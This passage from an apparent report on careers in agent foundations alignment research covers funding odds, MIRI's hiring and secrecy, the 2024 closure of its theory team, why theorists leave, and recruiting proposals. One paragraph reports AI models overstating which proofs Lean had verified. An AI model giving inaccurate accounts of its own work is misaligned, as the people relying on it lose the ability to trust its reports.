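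An academic post is probably the best alternative for people who can get one. By the same arithmetic, a doctoral student with four years of funding could receive decisions on 11 outside grant applications, which would give a 96% chance of winning at least one. Universities sponsor visas, and many American ones provide health insurance, so a PhD can solve problems that a modest grant would not. Wentworth, who is scathing about academia, accepts that people already in it have more room to direct their research toward alignment without becoming independent researchers.

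However, a PhD student also has to write a thesis that someone will supervise. One reader of Wentworth's guide, then in the seventh year of a PhD, was working on a thesis that seemed very unlikely to have any bearing on alignment. The reader advised others to treat only the first couple of years as preparation and then start the work they were preparing for. That is possible with a tolerant supervisor in a suitable area of mathematics, computer science or philosophy. A PhD does little to help someone who finished a degree ten years ago and has a mortgage, since a doctoral stipend may not cover the payments.

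## Personal contacts and living in Berkeley

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth roughly summarizes what a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund told him about how people usually won its grants for alignment research. Some applicants wrote an application that clearly showed they understood the alignment problem and had a real strategy. Others had a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted, which in practice meant an established alignment researcher. The rest had written posts or comments online that showed the same understanding.

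Few people succeeded on the application alone. The manager wanted something like an email explaining the plan, but many applicants wrote as if they were applying to an academic funder. Wentworth expected most newcomers to get in through public writing.

Even people who write publicly may need contacts to get their work read. Wentworth notes that experienced researchers ignore most posts, and recommends messaging them to ask for feedback. He writes that posts and comments do eventually lead to contacts, but that this takes quite a while, especially for people outside the San Francisco Bay Area. MIRI, for years the main employer in agent foundations, was in Berkeley, on the east side of the bay.

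### What a reference is worth

References help a funder that cannot judge the research itself. Suppose again that 20 in 100 applicants would do valuable work. A referee who knows the applicants well recommends 80% of those 20 and 20% of the other 80, which is 16 people from each group. Half of the recommended applicants would then do valuable work, compared with a fifth of all applicants.

Now suppose only 30 of the 100 know a suitable referee, and good applicants are no more likely to know one than the rest. If the funder supports only people with a recommendation, it funds about 5 of the 20 good applicants. Of the other 15, one has a referee who misjudges them and 14 know no suitable referee. Able people probably find contacts more easily than this assumes, so the real loss may be smaller. But the funder would never notice the loss, because its grantees would be doing well.

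### MIRI's workshops and hiring

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) asked for the ability of a very good Google programmer, but not a doctorate, a background in machine learning or earlier research. It suggested that readers who knew somebody at MIRI could talk to that person. Others could contact a recruiter, apply for a job, or try to attend a workshop that MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning techniques. Anyone could apply to these workshops or nominate a friend, but the recruiter admitted only people he "arbitrarily" judged were probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar.

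MIRI recommended that mathematicians interested in agent foundations instead attend its summer program, which took 30 fellows in 2018, or do one of its internships, which took 6. CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* advertised the 2019 program as a retreat in the Bay Area from August 9 to 24, with several days of research alongside MIRI staff. An organizer who posts as colm said that the computer scientists' workshops ran about every two months, but the summer program only once a year. A mathematician who could not get to California that August would have had to wait a year for the next summer program.

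Working together for two weeks at a retreat is probably a better test of a theorist than an interview, particularly if the applicant has no papers. MIRI had also required its hires to share its taste in problems very closely, which is hard to assess in writing. But a retreat favors people who can leave a job or family for that long and who get on well with the staff.

Viktoria Malyasova was living in Russia when she applied to MIRI, as she describes in *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next* (2022). She hoped to become a researcher, but applied for a software job because it looked like the easiest way in for a foreigner. MIRI rejected her after a test, and its recruiter sent her a list of tasks that might change his mind, each about a week's work. She completed one and reminded him of the deadline for H-1B work visas, which passed without a reply. Two months later he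 wrote that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and that he had put her on a list of people to contact when it resumed, but nobody contacted her. She took a machine-learning job in Germany, won a green card in the American visa lottery, and moved to the United States, where she joined the MATS program.

Malyasova suspects that MIRI no longer needed programmers and found it awkward to tell her. A former MIRI employee offered a more mundane explanation: applicants the staff did not know how to evaluate often waited a long time for an answer, and some never got one. Other readers pointed out that small organizations are often behind on their email, and that big technology companies treat applicants just as badly.

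Disorganization is the easier explanation to believe, but it also favors people with contacts. Malyasova found that MIRI's careers page was often out of date, and that its real needs came up on Twitter, on Reddit or in LessWrong comments. Someone who had lunch with the staff could ask them directly. She also realized that she had been giving up too early when contacting people. She now follows up three times as a rule and says she can always reach people, and she found several in AI safety who were happy to help a newcomer.

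### Shared offices and social life

From August 2021 to March 2023, many people working on alignment in Berkeley used the Lightcone Offices. Around 500 to 600 people passed through, including guests and partygoers. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who helped run the offices, explain their decision to close them in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Habryka was also the fund manager who had told Wentworth about the three routes, and his team ran LessWrong, where newcomers published their ideas. The same person could therefore be a newcomer's grantmaker, office host and forum moderator.

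Habryka writes that he felt strong social pressure to keep out "interesting but socially slightly awkward people", and that he gave in to it, which he thought was probably a terrible mistake. He also worried that the offices had strengthened a social hierarchy based on things he did not care about, and that even he might be left out of some inner circle. He does not say how many people he turned away, but his account is believable because he had reason to play this down. Awkward people can prove theorems as well as anyone, so they were kept out for a reason unrelated to their ability.

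It is less clear how much the offices helped the people who got in. Pace thought few new projects had come from collaborations there, except between people who already had a long history together. He named some other exceptions, including a series of mathematics talks and some exercises that Wentworth ran. He also learned of benefits he had not known about when he interviewed the leaders of three organizations in the building and 13 other people. Habryka and Pace closed the offices mainly because they had lost trust in the wider movement the offices served, particularly after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so the closure is not much evidence that the offices failed as a place to meet.

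Another shared office opened in downtown Berkeley the same month. *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* reports that the office has about 30 members, most of them from four organizations, and invites applications from individuals and groups.

Contacts also came from friendships and shared houses. Jessica Taylor chose MIRI over a job at Google and worked there from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she writes that she did some of her best research at MIRI, including work on logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. She met many of her friends through MIRI and the community around it. But she writes that many people socialized mostly within that community, and that she and others became distant from family and old friends. A parent of small children, or someone whose partner had no interest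 in AI, would have found it hard to join in.

Taylor connects this environment with several mental health crises, including her own. A psychiatrist replied that most of these people had been involved with a separate group that was hostile to MIRI, but admitted to lacking hard evidence for some of the points. Taylor does not regret choosing MIRI and doubts that Google or a university would have been better for her.

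### MIRI's secrecy

While Taylor was there, MIRI became very secretive about its research. She writes that MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it decided to release them. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) called this the most extreme reaction Axios had seen to worries about publishing dangerous AI research. MIRI said that a better theory of how minds pursue goals might help people build more capable AI as well as safer AI. Its researchers had been holding back from ideas for this reason, and reported thinking more freely in private. Explaining half-formed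 ideas also took time, and MIRI doubted that outsiders got much from them. It expected the policy to speed up its research significantly.

MIRI acknowledged that doing less public work would give it fewer chances to try out collaborations, making it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers. It would also get less feedback from visitors and scholars elsewhere. It hoped to offset the recruitment problem through its workshops, summer program and conversations with applicants. As MIRI published less, newcomers therefore had more need to meet its staff.

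In the announcement, Nate Soares mentions that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, which was about self-trust, and that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." A student in another country who read this would have known that a solution existed but not what it was. Someone who worked with Soares had a much better chance of finding out.

MIRI still published some agent foundations theory under the policy, including the Cartesian frames work that it praised in 2020. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee thought that a critic had somewhat overstated how much work the institute had withheld for fear of speeding up AI.

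Abram Demski came to doubt the policy after working under it. He writes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research, and his impression is that this slows it down significantly. He adds that people at MIRI always had the idea that something would happen if they found a good enough result, but it was unclear to him what. He still thinks some work should be secret, roughly the work that would make AI dangerously capable.

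Nobody measured the speed of research before and after the change, so there is only Demski's judgment against MIRI's forecast. The failure of MIRI's engineering-heavy program does not settle the disagreement, because public research programs fail too. But Demski's explanation is plausible for agent foundations in particular, because no experiment will expose a subtle mistake in, say, a definition of trust. The researcher has to rely on another person noticing it, and secrecy reduces the number of people who might. Demski has since tried holding his research calls as open discussions, so that newcomers can hear how he thinks without living nearby.

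### Where people met in 2026

In 2018, MIRI required anyone on the projects it found most exciting to be in Berkeley. Dovetail preferred fellows in the UK in 2025 and required them to live there in 2026, so someone living in Berkeley could not have taken up the 2026 fellowship. Dovetail has no office, and in 2025 one of its leaders lived in the UK and the other in the Bay Area.

Newcomers could also meet researchers at three events. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited people to a small conference in Pittsburgh in March. AFFINE's *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* offered a month of study in the Czech countryside from late April. In August, Iliad brought its larger theory conference back to Berkeley. The autumn fellowship at MATS was split between Berkeley and London.

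| Group or event | Location in 2026 | People | Time there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail | Remote, with new fellows in the UK | About 6–8 | None required |
| Abram Demski | Grand Rapids, Michigan | 1 | Not applicable |
| Principia (neighboring theory) | London | A few fellows | 6 months |
| AFFINE seminar | Hostačov, near Prague | Up to 30 learners | 1 month |
| Agent Foundations 2026 | Pittsburgh | About 35 | 5 days |
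| ILIAD 2026 | Berkeley | 150–200 | 5 days |
| MATS autumn fellowship | Berkeley and London | All of AI safety | About 10 weeks |

CORAL does not seem to advertise a location.

Berkeley still hosts the biggest gathering, ILIAD, but no longer accounts for most of the time people spend together at gatherings. At the planned sizes, ILIAD provides between 750 and 1,000 person-days, compared with about 900 for AFFINE's seminar, if full, and 175 for the Pittsburgh conference. Much of ILIAD also covers other kinds of theory. Its tickets are free and it offers help with travel to people who need it, so a newcomer can visit Berkeley for a week without paying a year's rent there.

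Many of the people are the same, however. Alex Altair was once a MIRI fellow and a MATS scholar, according to Dovetail. Demski was among the twelve mentors AFFINE announced, some of whom were remote. A month with several of these mentors could give a newcomer the kind of reference that once came from working in a Berkeley office.

It is harder to judge whether newcomers depend less on references. Dovetail's description of its selection process doesn't mention them. Applicants fill in a form and have two interviews, and then Dovetail pays them £200 to spend six to ten hours writing a research proposal, which lets people it doesn't know show what they can do. AFFINE also used an open form, but asked readers to recommend people they knew. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, the money for agent foundations went to people with established reputations, and nobody seems to have published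 how many successful newcomers had a reference. Location clearly matters less than it did, and contacts probably matter less for a ten-week fellowship, but there is little sign that they matter less for a grant.

Remote work also avoids some visa problems. Malyasova worried that an H-1B would last at most six years, and the MIRI recruiter could not tell her whether MIRI sponsored green cards. MATS offers immigration support for its Berkeley office. MIRI's *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* ruled out visa sponsorship for a 2026 program on AI governance, but fellows could do nearly all of it from home. Residence rules like Dovetail's create a different obstacle, since a mathematician in India who cannot get an American visa may find it just as hard to get permission to live and work in Britain.

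### Learning from people without copying them

MIRI's 2018 announcement warned readers that MIRI's outlook might seem weird at first. It said the outlook made sense to some people only after months or years of "slowly rubbing off on them", and suggested spending time with people in or near MIRI. It also acknowledged that the people it had rubbed off on might have been "tricked by false-but-compelling ideas". Someone in the middle of this process would have trouble telling whether they were being tricked or coming to understand the outlook.

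There are good reasons to learn in person anyway. Researchers often have useful intuitions before they can write them down clearly. Soares gives the example of Michael Faraday, whose understanding of electricity and magnetism filled hundreds of pages of laboratory notes before James Clerk Maxwell put it into a few equations. Talking to Faraday would presumably have been quicker than reading the notes. Dovetail's groups meet two to five times a week because its research problems take a long time to convey. It finds that live meetings regularly produce new ideas, although some people get less done with so many meetings.

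Taylor's account shows a drawback of being close to the community. She doubted that human-level AI would arrive soon, and people worked hard to change her mind. Someone in the community told her that to hold this view, she must think she was better at "meta-rationality" than Eliezer Yudkowsky. She adds that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this way of arguing. The forecast that such AI would arrive soon may have been right, but this argument gave her no reason to believe it. Habryka reports that many alignment researchers said they thought better after leaving Berkeley or distancing themselves from its social core, though he did not know whether their work had improved.

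Tsvi Benson-Tilsen warns against deference mainly on background questions. But in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he also complains that people in the field fail to build on what others have learned. He wants newcomers to study other researchers' conclusions while still doubting the assumptions behind them. He thinks people who ask "alignment to what?" are often just picking the easiest assumption to question, and so avoid hearing what someone more experienced is trying to tell them.

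He advises mentors to be firm but abstract, like a climbing coach who tells a student to try a wider range of moves but not where to put each foot. If a mentor tells a student to trust a particular expert on a central question, the student mostly learns to rely on someone else's judgment.

Shared assumptions also make agreement less informative. Suppose n researchers each estimate how promising an approach is. Their errors are equally large and average out to zero, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

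n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty researchers whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 count as about 7 researchers with independent errors. If ρ is 0.3, they count as about 3, and recruiting a thousand more people with equally correlated errors would not bring the total above 3.4. A funder who asks several friends in the same circle for references has a similar problem.

Spreading the field across several countries may lower ρ, but only if people there learn from different sources. A student in Prague who has the same mentors and reads the same forum posts as everyone in Berkeley will probably make many of the same mistakes. Some agreement is useful, since two people cannot easily prove parts of the same theorem if they use different definitions. A newcomer can accept a mentor's definitions during a project and still doubt that the project is worth doing.

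## Why researchers leave for empirical work, policy or other fields

At the end of June 2024, MIRI parted with its whole agent foundations team, the largest single loss of jobs in the field. MIRI's leaders no longer expected the research to produce results in time. Elsewhere, people have given up alignment research after their funding ended, or because they came to think other work mattered more.

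### The closing of MIRI's team

MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) opens with a plan to persuade policymakers and the public that they urgently need to shut down development of the most advanced AI. It also announces that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI. As AI improved, both had become more pessimistic that this kind of work would yield significant results soon enough, and had turned to other priorities.

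In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median respondent expected general AI in nine years, which gives an idea of what "soon enough" meant. The mean was 14.6 years, but one person had answered 52.

MIRI considered at least two ways of keeping the team. One was to change what the team worked on. Earlier that year, a staff member who dissented from MIRI's new strategy had similarly proposed using its agent foundations experience to develop theoretical frameworks that could support regulation. The other option was fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity holds and administers money donated to a particular group. The team would have become independent under MIRI's legal umbrella, as a group called AI Impacts had done. MIRI decided that parting ways made the most sense, but the announcement does not explain why it rejected the alternatives.

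Lack of money was probably not the reason. Later that year, MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve and to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. Employing five researchers at an assumed $200,000 each would have added $1 million a year and still left about two years of reserves, the minimum MIRI aims for. Sponsoring a team that raised its own funds would have cost much less. The quality of the work does not seem to have been the reason either. The announcement called some of it stellar, and a MIRI employee later counted the team among the institute's clear successes in a personal view of its record.

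Readers disagreed about whether the split was a mistake. One had drafted an open letter against it, arguing that the research might be critical and that the field should be ready for a period when AI could help with it. After talking to the team, this reader decided the researchers would be better off outside an organization that had no hope for their work, and started helping them look for a new institution. Another reader thought both sides could gain, because MIRI would be free to take more controversial political positions and the theorists could approach funders who disliked those positions.

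Someone else was surprised that MIRI, which was campaigning for a pause in AI development, would drop the people who might make use of one, and wondered how Garrabrant and Demski would support themselves. A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and thought it good on balance that agent foundations existed, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in the field to keep funding it themselves.

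MIRI now spends most of its program money on communications and governance. Its projected 2026 budget was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, a category that includes most of its governance work. It has promoted a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares and drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It has also started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and planned an eight-week governance fellowship for early 2026 that paid $1,200 a week. In late 2025 MIRI still supported a small amount of in-house alignment research, though some outsiders concluded that it had stopped funding any.

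### Where the theorists went

The table lists nine well-known theorists and their latest known work. Where a theorist has not recently described their own situation, the entry is based on grants or a colleague's account.

| Theorist | Background | Latest known work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski | MIRI's team | Still in the field | His own reports, 2026 |
| Sam Eisenstat | MIRI's team | Still in the field | Grant in 2025, and Demski's account of his recent theory |
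| Alex Altair | Former MIRI fellow | Still in the field | Dovetail's fellowship, 2026 |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Leads CORAL | Still in the field | Her own funding request, and a grant in 2025 |
| John Wentworth | Independent | Still in the field | Grant in 2025, and a collaborator's account, 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger | MIRI researcher | Empirical alignment, at Anthropic | His own post |
| Nate Soares | MIRI's president | Communications and policy | Book and public appearances, 2025 |
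| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI's co-founder | Communications and policy | Book and public appearances, 2025 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | MIRI researcher | Human intelligence enhancement | His own profile |

It is unclear what four others are doing now. MIRI said in 2024 that Garrabrant would work independently, but he seems to have made no statement since. Jessica Taylor left MIRI in 2017. Marcello Herreshoff wrote the first tiling paper with Yudkowsky. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. That would put him under policy, but his position may have changed since.

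Of 13 people, five are still in the field, four have left, and four are untraced. Between 38% and 69% have stayed, depending on what the untraced four are doing.

Even that range may be too high, because a theorist has to be fairly well known to get onto the list. Someone who spent a year on decision theory, published two posts and went back to software in 2019 would not be on it. The same bias affects the apparent reasons for leaving. Demski and Eisenstat lost their positions and stayed in the field, while the four who left all seem to have chosen other work. Losing a salary may still drive people out, because Demski and Eisenstat had reputations that could attract donors, and people who could not attract any are most likely to be missing from the list.

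### When a job or a grant ends

Demski lost his job at MIRI because Soares and Yudkowsky had given up on agent foundations, though he had not. He also had his own reasons to want a change. He wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that his years there had left him feeling somewhat burned out about highly secretive work. But he wanted to do much the same research in the open, and by the time of his *Understanding Trust Project Update* he was already looking for funding for 2027.

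The closest published case of money running out comes from alignment research in general. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes an independent researcher's four-year attempt to enter the field. Christiano helped the researcher get nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020, and they then applied for more. They call funding the main requirement because it makes everything else possible.

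The researcher does not blame the funders, however, and writes that people treated them well and that they were the only one who should have acted differently. This makes the case harder to classify than the dates suggest. A funder may decline to renew a grant because the work is weak, but the work may be weak because the researcher spent months worrying about the next grant. The researcher might not know whether the weak work or the worry about funding came first.

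Demski would presumably have carried on without a break if a steady salary had been available, and the independent researcher might have stayed too. A salary would make no difference to someone who has changed their mind about the research.

### Changing one's mind

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at MIRI and concluded that he was not smart enough to work out how to stop AI from destroying humanity, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* He does not think anybody else is either. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to build a case for editing the genes of human embryos. He hopes that some of the people born this way would be intelligent enough to solve alignment.

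Benson-Tilsen does not seem to have left for the money. His old field had few funders, but he had no funding in the new one. When asked in *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses* what funding he had raised, he answered that he had none and was spending his "meager personal savings".

He also doesn't think agent foundations is worthless. In the discussion of *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he imagines people in ancient Greece trying to reach the moon. In his analogy, most current alignment research resembles drawing better pictures of the moon by eye. Some interpretability research is like learning to grind stone, which might one day lead to telescopes. Agent foundations is like mathematicians playing around, which eventually produces the calculus a moon mission needs but takes a very long time.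 He would keep some of it going, but he thinks amplifying human intelligence is more worthwhile than attempting alignment directly, and that stopping research on more capable AI is also more important.

Benson-Tilsen's alternative is also slow, since a child born in 2035 with edited genes would be 25 in 2060. He calls this a very common objection in an *FAQ* on whether general AI will come too soon for the technology to help. His own forecasts are long by the standards of the field. Mother Jones reports that he puts the odds of the kind of AI he fears at around 20% by 2050. Someone who expects such AI in five years has even less reason to work on embryo editing than on agent foundations. In *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*, he accepts that AI may arrive first, but argues that his approach, unlike AI, does not carry a huge risk of killing everyone.

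He shares part of this outlook with the people who closed MIRI's team. Soares and Yudkowsky both think humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence, and should leave it to people with enhanced intelligence. One reader of MIRI's announcement worried that such people would pose their own alignment problem, since humans often despise those they consider stupid.

Evan Hubinger left theory at MIRI but stayed in alignment, moving to empirical work. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, he found it reasonable for a lab to build leading AI models so that it can do safety research on them and have more influence over other labs, especially if it takes precautions such as not publishing capability advances. He was quite uncertain about this. He kept an affiliation with MIRI and had nothing against it, though he thought its hiring bar was too high and wished it would take on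 more researchers.

Unlike Alice in Wentworth's story, who leaves a hard problem because she has no results to show, Hubinger describes a positive reason to go to a particular company. A theorist can work anywhere, but someone who wants to experiment on the most advanced models usually needs a lab that has them. It is less clear from his account whether salary and job security also influenced him, since people rarely mention those in an announcement, though there is nothing wrong with wanting them.

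People also sometimes move into theory from other work. A former manager of MIRI's communications team, who had a background in software, felt badly underused after the book launch. In January 2026 they started full-time technical research with Wentworth on natural abstractions, and later reported that they had so far done more studying than new thinking. They had left MIRI and were waiting to hear about a grant.

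### Whether the losses are unusual

Training programs' figures are too coarse to show how many newcomers stay in agent foundations. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a secondary source, reports that 78% of alumni of the MATS mentoring program do alignment work, but it does not separate theory from experiment. An alumnus who studied under a theorist and now trains models at a company would count among the 78% despite having left agent foundations.

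MATS's published alumni survey had a 46% response rate. If the 78% comes from a survey with that response rate, the true share of alumni doing alignment work could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents do, to 90%, if all of them do. People who have left alignment are probably less inclined to answer a survey from an alignment program, so the true share is likely below 78%.

A comparison with postdocs in mathematics or physics would be more useful, because they too have years of technical training and short contracts. But there is no reliable attrition rate for agent foundations to compare with theirs. A fair comparison would also have to define leaving the same way for both groups, as leaving either the subfield or the wider field. Most statistics on physicists would not count a switch from string theory to condensed matter as a departure, but a theorist who switches from tiling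 agents to interpretability has left agent foundations while staying in alignment.

It would also need many years of data. Suppose agent foundations has 20 researchers and each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. On average two would leave each year, but in about one year in eight nobody would, and about as often at least four would. One bad year would therefore be weak evidence that the field loses people faster than physics does. MIRI's closure is even less useful for estimating a yearly rate, because a single decision ended several jobs at once.

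Closures of this kind also happen in empirical alignment. According to MIRI's newsletter, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. The company had launched the team only the year before, with the aim of solving alignment in four years. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power. Its members had skills that several labs and nonprofits hire for, whereas a theorist whose team closes has only a handful of posts to apply for in the whole field.

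### The case for leaving

Short forecasts for advanced AI give theorists a good reason to leave, and a simple calculation shows how strong it is. Suppose the chance that such AI arrives is the same each year, and the median forecast is m years. The chance that it has not yet arrived halves every m years, so a project that needs t years has this chance of finishing first:

P = 2^(−t/m)

If the median is nine years, as in MIRI's poll, a two-year project has an 86% chance of finishing in time and a twenty-year project has a 21% chance. If the median drops to three years, the two-year project still has a 63% chance, but the twenty-year project has only a 1% chance.

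A theorist with a nine-year median should therefore prefer the long project if its success would be worth more than four times as much as a quick experimental project's. With a three-year median, the threshold is 64 times. Someone who thought agent foundations was ten times as valuable would be right to stay under the first forecast and leave under the second, even if their opinion of the theory had not changed.

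The calculation gives the long project no value until it is finished, which is too harsh. Resolution, a new nonprofit that combines alignment theory with experiments, expects some of the deeper ideas in ambitious agendas, including agent foundations, to be useful with existing language models. But it notes that none of the nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies train the largest models. Its founders think superintelligence might arrive in the next few years, and they calculate that separate groups exchanging ideas every six months would have time for very few exchanges.

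There are also personal reasons to leave. Benson-Tilsen tells newcomers that working on the most important problems brings less money, less mentoring and fewer colleagues than working on easier ones, and that they should keep a way out wherever possible. He would rather someone say "I don't want to pay that really high price" than take a related job and try to convince themselves that it addresses the hard parts. He thinks that kind of self-persuasion is unhealthy and misleads everyone else about what the research is for. By that standard, a theorist who openly leaves for a well-paid job has done the field less harm than one who still claims to work on the hard problems but no longer does.

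### What a pause or AI assistance would change

Defenders of theory mostly accept the arithmetic, but argue that a twenty-year project might still finish in time, either because governments pause AI development or because AI speeds up the research. The same formula can be used to estimate how much each possibility would help.

| Assumption | Median of 9 years | Median of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| No pause and no help from AI | 21% | 1% |
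| 10% chance of a twenty-year pause, starting now | 29% | 11% |
| AI doubles the speed of research | 46% | 10% |
| AI makes research five times as fast | 73% | 40% |

For someone with a three-year median, even a 10% chance of a long pause accounts for nearly all of the project's chance of success. A short pause helps much less, since a guaranteed two-year pause would raise the chance of success only from 1.0% to 1.6%.

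This makes MIRI's position look odd at first, because it campaigns for a long halt but gave up the research that a halt would help most. A critic in the discussion of the closure argued that delaying AI by a year achieves little if nobody does useful alignment research in that year, and that the aim should be to maximize the delay multiplied by the rate of new insights. Soares and Yudkowsky can answer that enhanced people should do the research, and that much of the pause would be spent producing them. The reader who asked how the theorists would support themselves had anticipated this answer, and thought MIRI would still want to give those people as much earlier work as possible.

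It is less obvious that today's theorists have to stay in the field until a pause begins. If the pause lasts twenty years, new people could train for four and still have sixteen left. But somebody has to train them, and much of what current researchers know is scattered across forum posts or has never been written down. The former communications manager found that a few hours of explanation from Wentworth provided about a week of material, much of which Wentworth had never properly explained in writing. Keeping a few experienced people in the field would therefore be a modest precaution, but this is a much weaker argument for keeping everyone.

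AI assistance is already attracting far more money than the prospect of a pause ever brought to theory. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. That is about a hundred times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for agent foundations in 2025, though Resolution covers much more than agent foundations. Its founders include Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured position in pure mathematics to work on alignment. It aims to employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time people within two years. Theorists who left because there were no jobs may now have somewhere to apply, but Resolution has no current plans to hire newcomers who need a lot of mentoring.

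Resolution argues that theory suits automation because researchers can check AI's work against proofs as well as experiments, but says it is not confident that automation will work in time. Choosing the right definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and Resolution's founders think current models have worse judgment about this than the best human researchers.

Demski's experience supports both the hope and the doubt. In *What comes with cheap math?*, he describes two months of work with a collaborator and AI models on when people can justifiably trust an AI. The models produced many possible results and used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Several times, he found big gaps between what a model claimed and what Lean had verified. Even a correct proof did not show that the mathematics described real agents well, and he had to judge that himself. He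 could not confidently say that any of this was faster than working the old way.

A team at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact had a similar disappointment with experimental research. The team reported that a system it built to automate some of its own alignment research did not speed up its researchers in any valuable way, though it did reveal some of the ways automated research fails.

Neither report gives a speed for the formula, but both suggest that it is currently closer to one than to five. Demski mostly used Claude Opus 4.8. He was sure that another Claude model, Fable, would have done better, and he expects the quality of this kind of research to keep rising. But he would still have to read the results slowly enough to decide whether he believed them, and he expected a first draft in his own words to take at least another couple of weeks.

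## Proposals to bring in more people

People in and around agent foundations have proposed recruiting physicists, paying newcomers while they learn, teaching them in groups, and setting up an organization to sponsor researchers. Each proposal weakens a different selection effect, and some strengthen another. The programs run so far were small, and their organizers mostly recorded what participants wrote or how they felt about the program. None seems to have published how many participants were still in the field a year later.

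### Recruiting physicists

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc instead of students from effective altruism clubs. He also wants these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He thinks people in the current community reward each other for progress on easy problems, and that new arrivals need peers who encourage work on hard ones.

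Recruiting physicists would shorten ramp-up time, because they have already spent years learning the mathematics at universities' expense, but it would not ease the shortage of jobs. A postdoc has a salary and is usually competing for the next post, so a recruiter would have to offer something comparable. Wentworth doesn't estimate the cost, but at $100,000 per person-year, ten physicists would cost $2 million for two years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended about $1.5 million for the main agent foundations recipients in 2025. If funders also adopted the postdoc standard, self-taught people would find it harder to get in.

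One later reviewer summed up the proposal as "recruit smarter people to the field" and found it neither interesting nor insightful. That is a little unfair, since Wentworth names a discipline and a level of skill, but he has no plan for reaching physicists or persuading them to change fields. Another reviewer liked much of the essay, including its criticism of the clubs, but thought people could do great alignment work by following their curiosity and research taste without trying to solve the whole problem. If so, a recruiter who looked only for people determined to attack the core problem would turn away some good theorists.

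This kind of recruitment has already happened on a small scale. In April, the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) ran a notice in its bulletin for Dovetail, Alex Altair's research group, which wanted people with strong mathematical research ability whether or not they had worked on AI safety. Dovetail does not seem to have said how many people applied in response. Altair's earlier experience suggests that wide advertising also attracts people with no particular interest in agent foundations. His first applicants fell into two fairly distinct groups: people who already belonged to the agent foundations community in spirit, and people who were applying to everything vaguely related to AI. He suspected the second group came from his notices in large Slack workspaces. A mathematics department may be a better place to look, because its members at least have the right training.

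Correlated errors provide a reasonable argument for the separate community. Twenty researchers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are only as reliable as about 3 independent judges of whether an approach is promising. If they form two groups of ten, with the same correlation inside each group and none between them, they are as reliable as 5.4 independent judges. Physicists who trained alike might share more mistakes, but even if the correlation in their group were 0.5, the figure would be 4.3.

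The advantage shrinks if both groups learn the problem from the same people, which seems hard to avoid. Wentworth says physicists see where to begin once they understand the hard parts of alignment, but the people who can explain those parts to them are already in the field. A separate community would also be further from most of the field's money and from experimental researchers who might notice that a concept does not fit any real system.

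It is also unclear whether physicists would reward the right work. The first reviewer read most of the essay as a complaint from someone who likes physics-style approaches and dislikes the average alignment researcher's taste. A community of physicists might just have a different taste, with its own easy problems. Wentworth allows that some separation may happen by itself if enough physicists arrive, as it did on a very small scale at the ILIAD conference.

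### Paying people to learn at Dovetail

Dovetail pays newcomers while they learn, so they need less savings to start. Altair reports in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that by mid-February 2025 he had paid the four fellows in the first paid group about $24,000 in total, at $25 an hour. On average, each received $6,000 for roughly 250 hours, the equivalent of six full-time weeks, spread over three months. Altair found that it took about three months to get people up to speed. Dovetail later told applicants to expect about six weeks, which may well be the same amount of work. Because the fellows had worked fewer hours than he planned, he had enough left from his $60,000 grant to keep them on for another four months.

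The next two rounds had money from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), on rather different terms:

| | Advertised in 2025 | Advertised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
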